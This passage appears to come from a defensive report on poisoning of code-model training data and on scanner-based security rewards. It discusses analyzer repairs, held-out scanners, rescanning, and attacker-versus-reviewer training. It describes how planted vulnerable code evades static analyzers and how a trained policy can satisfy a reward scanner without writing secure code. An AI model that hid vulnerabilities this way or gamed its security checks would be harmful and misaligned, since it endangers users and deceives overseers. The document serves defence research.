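Grouping alerts by contributor is one way to do this. Suppose the 100,000 clean items come from 1,000 honest contributors with 100 items each, and the attacker's 100 items come from one account. Honest contributors average one alert each, and the attacker averages five. If the alerts are independent, three or four honest contributors will have five or more, and there is a 56% chance that the attacker will too. The defender can read everything from the few accounts with that many alerts. Attackers can spread their items over many accounts in response, and honest contributors who repeat a harmless habit may trigger many false alarms.

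### Repairing analyzers

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues published the fullest account in these sources of how developers respond to faults in their analyzers. Their system, LLM4SAST, found 66 faults in six tools. According to the abstract, developers had confirmed or fixed 32 of them, but a table in the paper lists 12 fixed and 24 confirmed, 36 in total. By either count, developers had neither confirmed nor fixed about half of the faults.

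Nine of the 12 fixes were in LockBud, an analyzer for Rust. The other five tools had 48 faults, and their developers had fixed three. Some of the reports may have been recent, so these counts do not measure how fast developers fix faults.

Finding the faults took fairly little human effort. LLM4SAST produced 4,830 program variants that passed its checks and sorted the suspicious ones into 102 groups, and the researchers examined one from each. Repairing a fault requires someone who understands the analyzer, and new faults appear as languages change. LockBud's developers, for example, traced one false alarm to an update of Rust's tools. Cao and colleagues add that some gaps may be deliberate choices to avoid false alarms, and that repairing those gaps would bring the false alarms back.

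The attacker can search again after a repair, but a good repair blocks every copy of a payload in every project that installs the update. Closing the largest gap in Cao's study would have raised the number of independent attempts needed for a 90% chance of success from 16 to 43, if the model found no replacement. Cao's team recommends repairs that cover a whole family of equivalent code, or converting code to a standard form before the analysis, because a patch for one pattern leaves its variants undetected.

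Neither study measured whether repairs made the next successful rewrite harder to find. Zhang's team used GitHub to report the faults it found, but a public report of a missed vulnerability is useful to attackers until users install the fix. Reporting such faults privately would be safer.

### Keeping some scanners out of the reward

A developer can leave one scanner out of the reward and use it only to check the policy's code. Training then doesn't directly reward the policy for avoiding that scanner's warnings. If warnings from the scanner in the reward fall to zero while warnings from the other hardly change, the policy may have learned to satisfy the first scanner without writing much safer code. *SecureCodeRL* lacks this check in its main results because it uses Bandit for both the penalty and the primary measure of security.

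Holding Semgrep back from the reward would make the reward weaker. On the GPT-4o programs, a reward that used only CodeQL would catch 34% of the vulnerable programs, compared with 58% for CodeQL and Semgrep together. Semgrep could then be used to check the result of training, and it flagged 36% of the vulnerable programs that CodeQL missed. Holding back CodeQL instead would work badly, since it flagged only 9% of the vulnerable programs that Semgrep missed. Developers should therefore measure how many vulnerable programs a scanner catches that the others miss before they hold it back.

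The closest test of holding a scanner out of training comes from Arunkumar and colleagues, who held out an exact grader and used it to measure at each step how far a faulty grader's scores had drifted from the correct ones. No scanner comes close to being an exact grader for security, so a held-out scanner would give a much less reliable signal.

Holding out a public scanner does little against a prepared attacker, who can run it along with all the others. Private rules are better, but they can leak. If a hub for training environments accepts or rejects each contribution soon after a private scan, the attacker learns the verdict and can try again from another account. Delaying decisions and giving no reasons would slow this down. A developer can also accidentally make a held-out scanner less useful as an independent check. Training 20 models and releasing the one with the fewest warnings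 from that scanner favours models whose vulnerabilities it misses.

### Rescanning old data

Planted code doesn't change when scanners are updated, so code that evades today's scanners may still be caught by next year's. If each yearly update had an independent 20% chance of flagging a particular payload, there would be a 49% chance that at least one of three updates flagged it.

Scanning can be quick. Pourleyli's team measured that Bandit and Semgrep needed less than two hours per 100,000 short programs. Keeping records is more work, because the developer has to store the training data, the source of each item, and a list of which models trained on it. Finding poison late also doesn't repair a model that has already learned from it. The developer would have to retrain the model or train the behavior out of it, and then find the insecure code that users have already accepted from it.

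Evidence on what a rescan would find is mixed. Cao reran the rewrites on a newer CodeQL release, which amounts to a small test of rescanning, and it detected none of the 70 hidden vulnerabilities. In Tang's study, CodeQL's recall almost tripled over five years, but so did its warnings about repaired code.

Updating a scanner can also remove warnings. *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold, 2024), a review of 89 papers, notes that a new version of a tool can give wildly different results. A rescan should therefore add to the old warnings instead of replacing them.

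An attacker can still benefit if the poisoned model is in use for long enough before scanners get rules that detect the vulnerability. Rescanning is more useful against someone who wants long-term access than against someone who needs the vulnerability for a few months.

### Rejecting code the analyzer cannot follow

An analyzer that loses track of untrusted data usually reports nothing, so the training pipeline counts the code as secure. The developer could add a third verdict, "undetermined", and discard such code or give it no security reward. No analyzer can correctly classify every program as secure or insecure, but a developer can limit training to code that the analyzer can classify.

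Rejecting every sample that the analyzer cannot fully analyze could discard a great deal of good data. In Tang's study, Semgrep reported parsing failures or timeouts in 79% of its cases, so rejecting them all would leave about a fifth of the collection. If the rule were part of a reward, it would also train the policy to avoid libraries for which the analyzer has no summaries, however useful they are. A developer could soften the rule by applying it only where untrusted data enters a call that the analyzer does not model.

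The rule also depends on the analyzer detecting its own failure. In Cao's study, 64 of the 70 rewrites exploited incomplete summaries, so a rule based on missing summaries would have let them through. It might have stopped the other six at most. A prepared attacker would use only supported libraries and look for errors in their summaries.

REAL is the closest evidence that a strict rule can work in training, because its policy learned to write database code that a strict detector could clear. But those programs were short and had a standard repair, so the result is little evidence of how a strict rule would work on large repositories, where the detector would leave more code undetermined, or against planted code that exploits a wrong summary.

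### Training a reviewer against an attacker

The moves above depend on people finding gaps and closing them. Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (*Peer Pressure*, 2026) automated part of this contest by training attacker and defender models against each other. The attacker completes a development task while hiding a known type of weakness in its changes. It is rewarded only if the code builds, passes its tests, does the task and can be broken by a real exploit. The defender reviews the changes and is rewarded for telling vulnerable code from clean code. The researchers use a static taint check to label the weaknesses, but they keep it out of the reward so that neither model can learn to satisfy an analyzer.

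A 7-billion-parameter defender reached a balanced accuracy of 64.8% on four applications it had not trained on. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of vulnerable changes flagged and the share of clean changes passed, so guessing would score 50%. Claude Opus 4.8, with no extra training, scored 4.4 points below the defender, and a model fine-tuned on a fixed set of examples scored 5.5 points below it. At 64.8%, a defender that did equally well on both kinds of change would miss about 35 of 100 vulnerable changes and raise false alarms on about 35 of 100 clean ones.

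When searching whole repositories, a larger version found 23 of 172 known vulnerabilities, while a fine-tuned model found ten. Training against an adapting attacker therefore helped, but the defender was still far from reliable.

The attackers in this experiment could hide only known types of weakness, and only in places where the researchers already had a working exploit, limits that a human attacker doesn't have. Pahwa's team also found that the defender's training reward keeps rising when the attacker stops improving, so they measured progress against an outside attacker and older opponents. A developer who tests a scanner against the same rewrites every year could be similarly misled.

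### Added cost or unearned trust

Supporters of scanning can accept everything above about determined attackers and still run scanners, because scanners stop careless attackers, restrict careful ones to certain weaknesses, and remove ordinary insecure code that nobody planted. Wadhams and colleagues found complaints about false alarms in more than two-thirds of the papers they reviewed, but still concluded that scanners are worth the effort of setting them up. But their review concerns software teams, whose code rarely comes from someone who has practiced evading the same scanner.

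Cao's team argues that an exploit test or a manual check should accompany a clean scan, citing research in which warnings that had disappeared for other reasons were recorded as fixed. Public scanners do not meet the standard that computer security applies to defences. As *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes it, a defence is robust only if the strongest attackers, with large computing budgets, cannot reliably evade it.

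An invented example shows where the two views differ. Suppose an attacker plants 100 vulnerable items, and human reviewers working without a scanner catch 40, leaving 60. A scanner that catches 30 first would leave 70 for the reviewers. If they still catch 40% of what they see, 42 items remain, fewer than without the scanner. If they relax because the code has passed a scan and catch only 10%, 63 remain, more than without it. In this example, the scanner helps as long as the reviewers catch more than about 14% of the vulnerable items that pass it.

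Now suppose the attacker has tested all 100 items against the same scanner. The scanner catches none of them, so any relaxation by the reviewers weakens detection with no offsetting benefit. The dispute therefore depends partly on how many attackers prepare this way, and partly on whether developers cut back on other checks after a clean scan. The experiments show that preparation requires few resources, but they cannot show how common it is. A company could measure whether its developers cut back by secretly adding known vulnerabilities that pass the scanner to its own review queue.

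The price that would deter an attacker is also in dispute. An extra $100 per payload might discourage someone who is experimenting, but it is trivial for a group that expects to break into many companies through one popular model. The difficulty of getting planted material into the training data and the risk of being traced probably matter more to such a group than the cost of passing a scanner.
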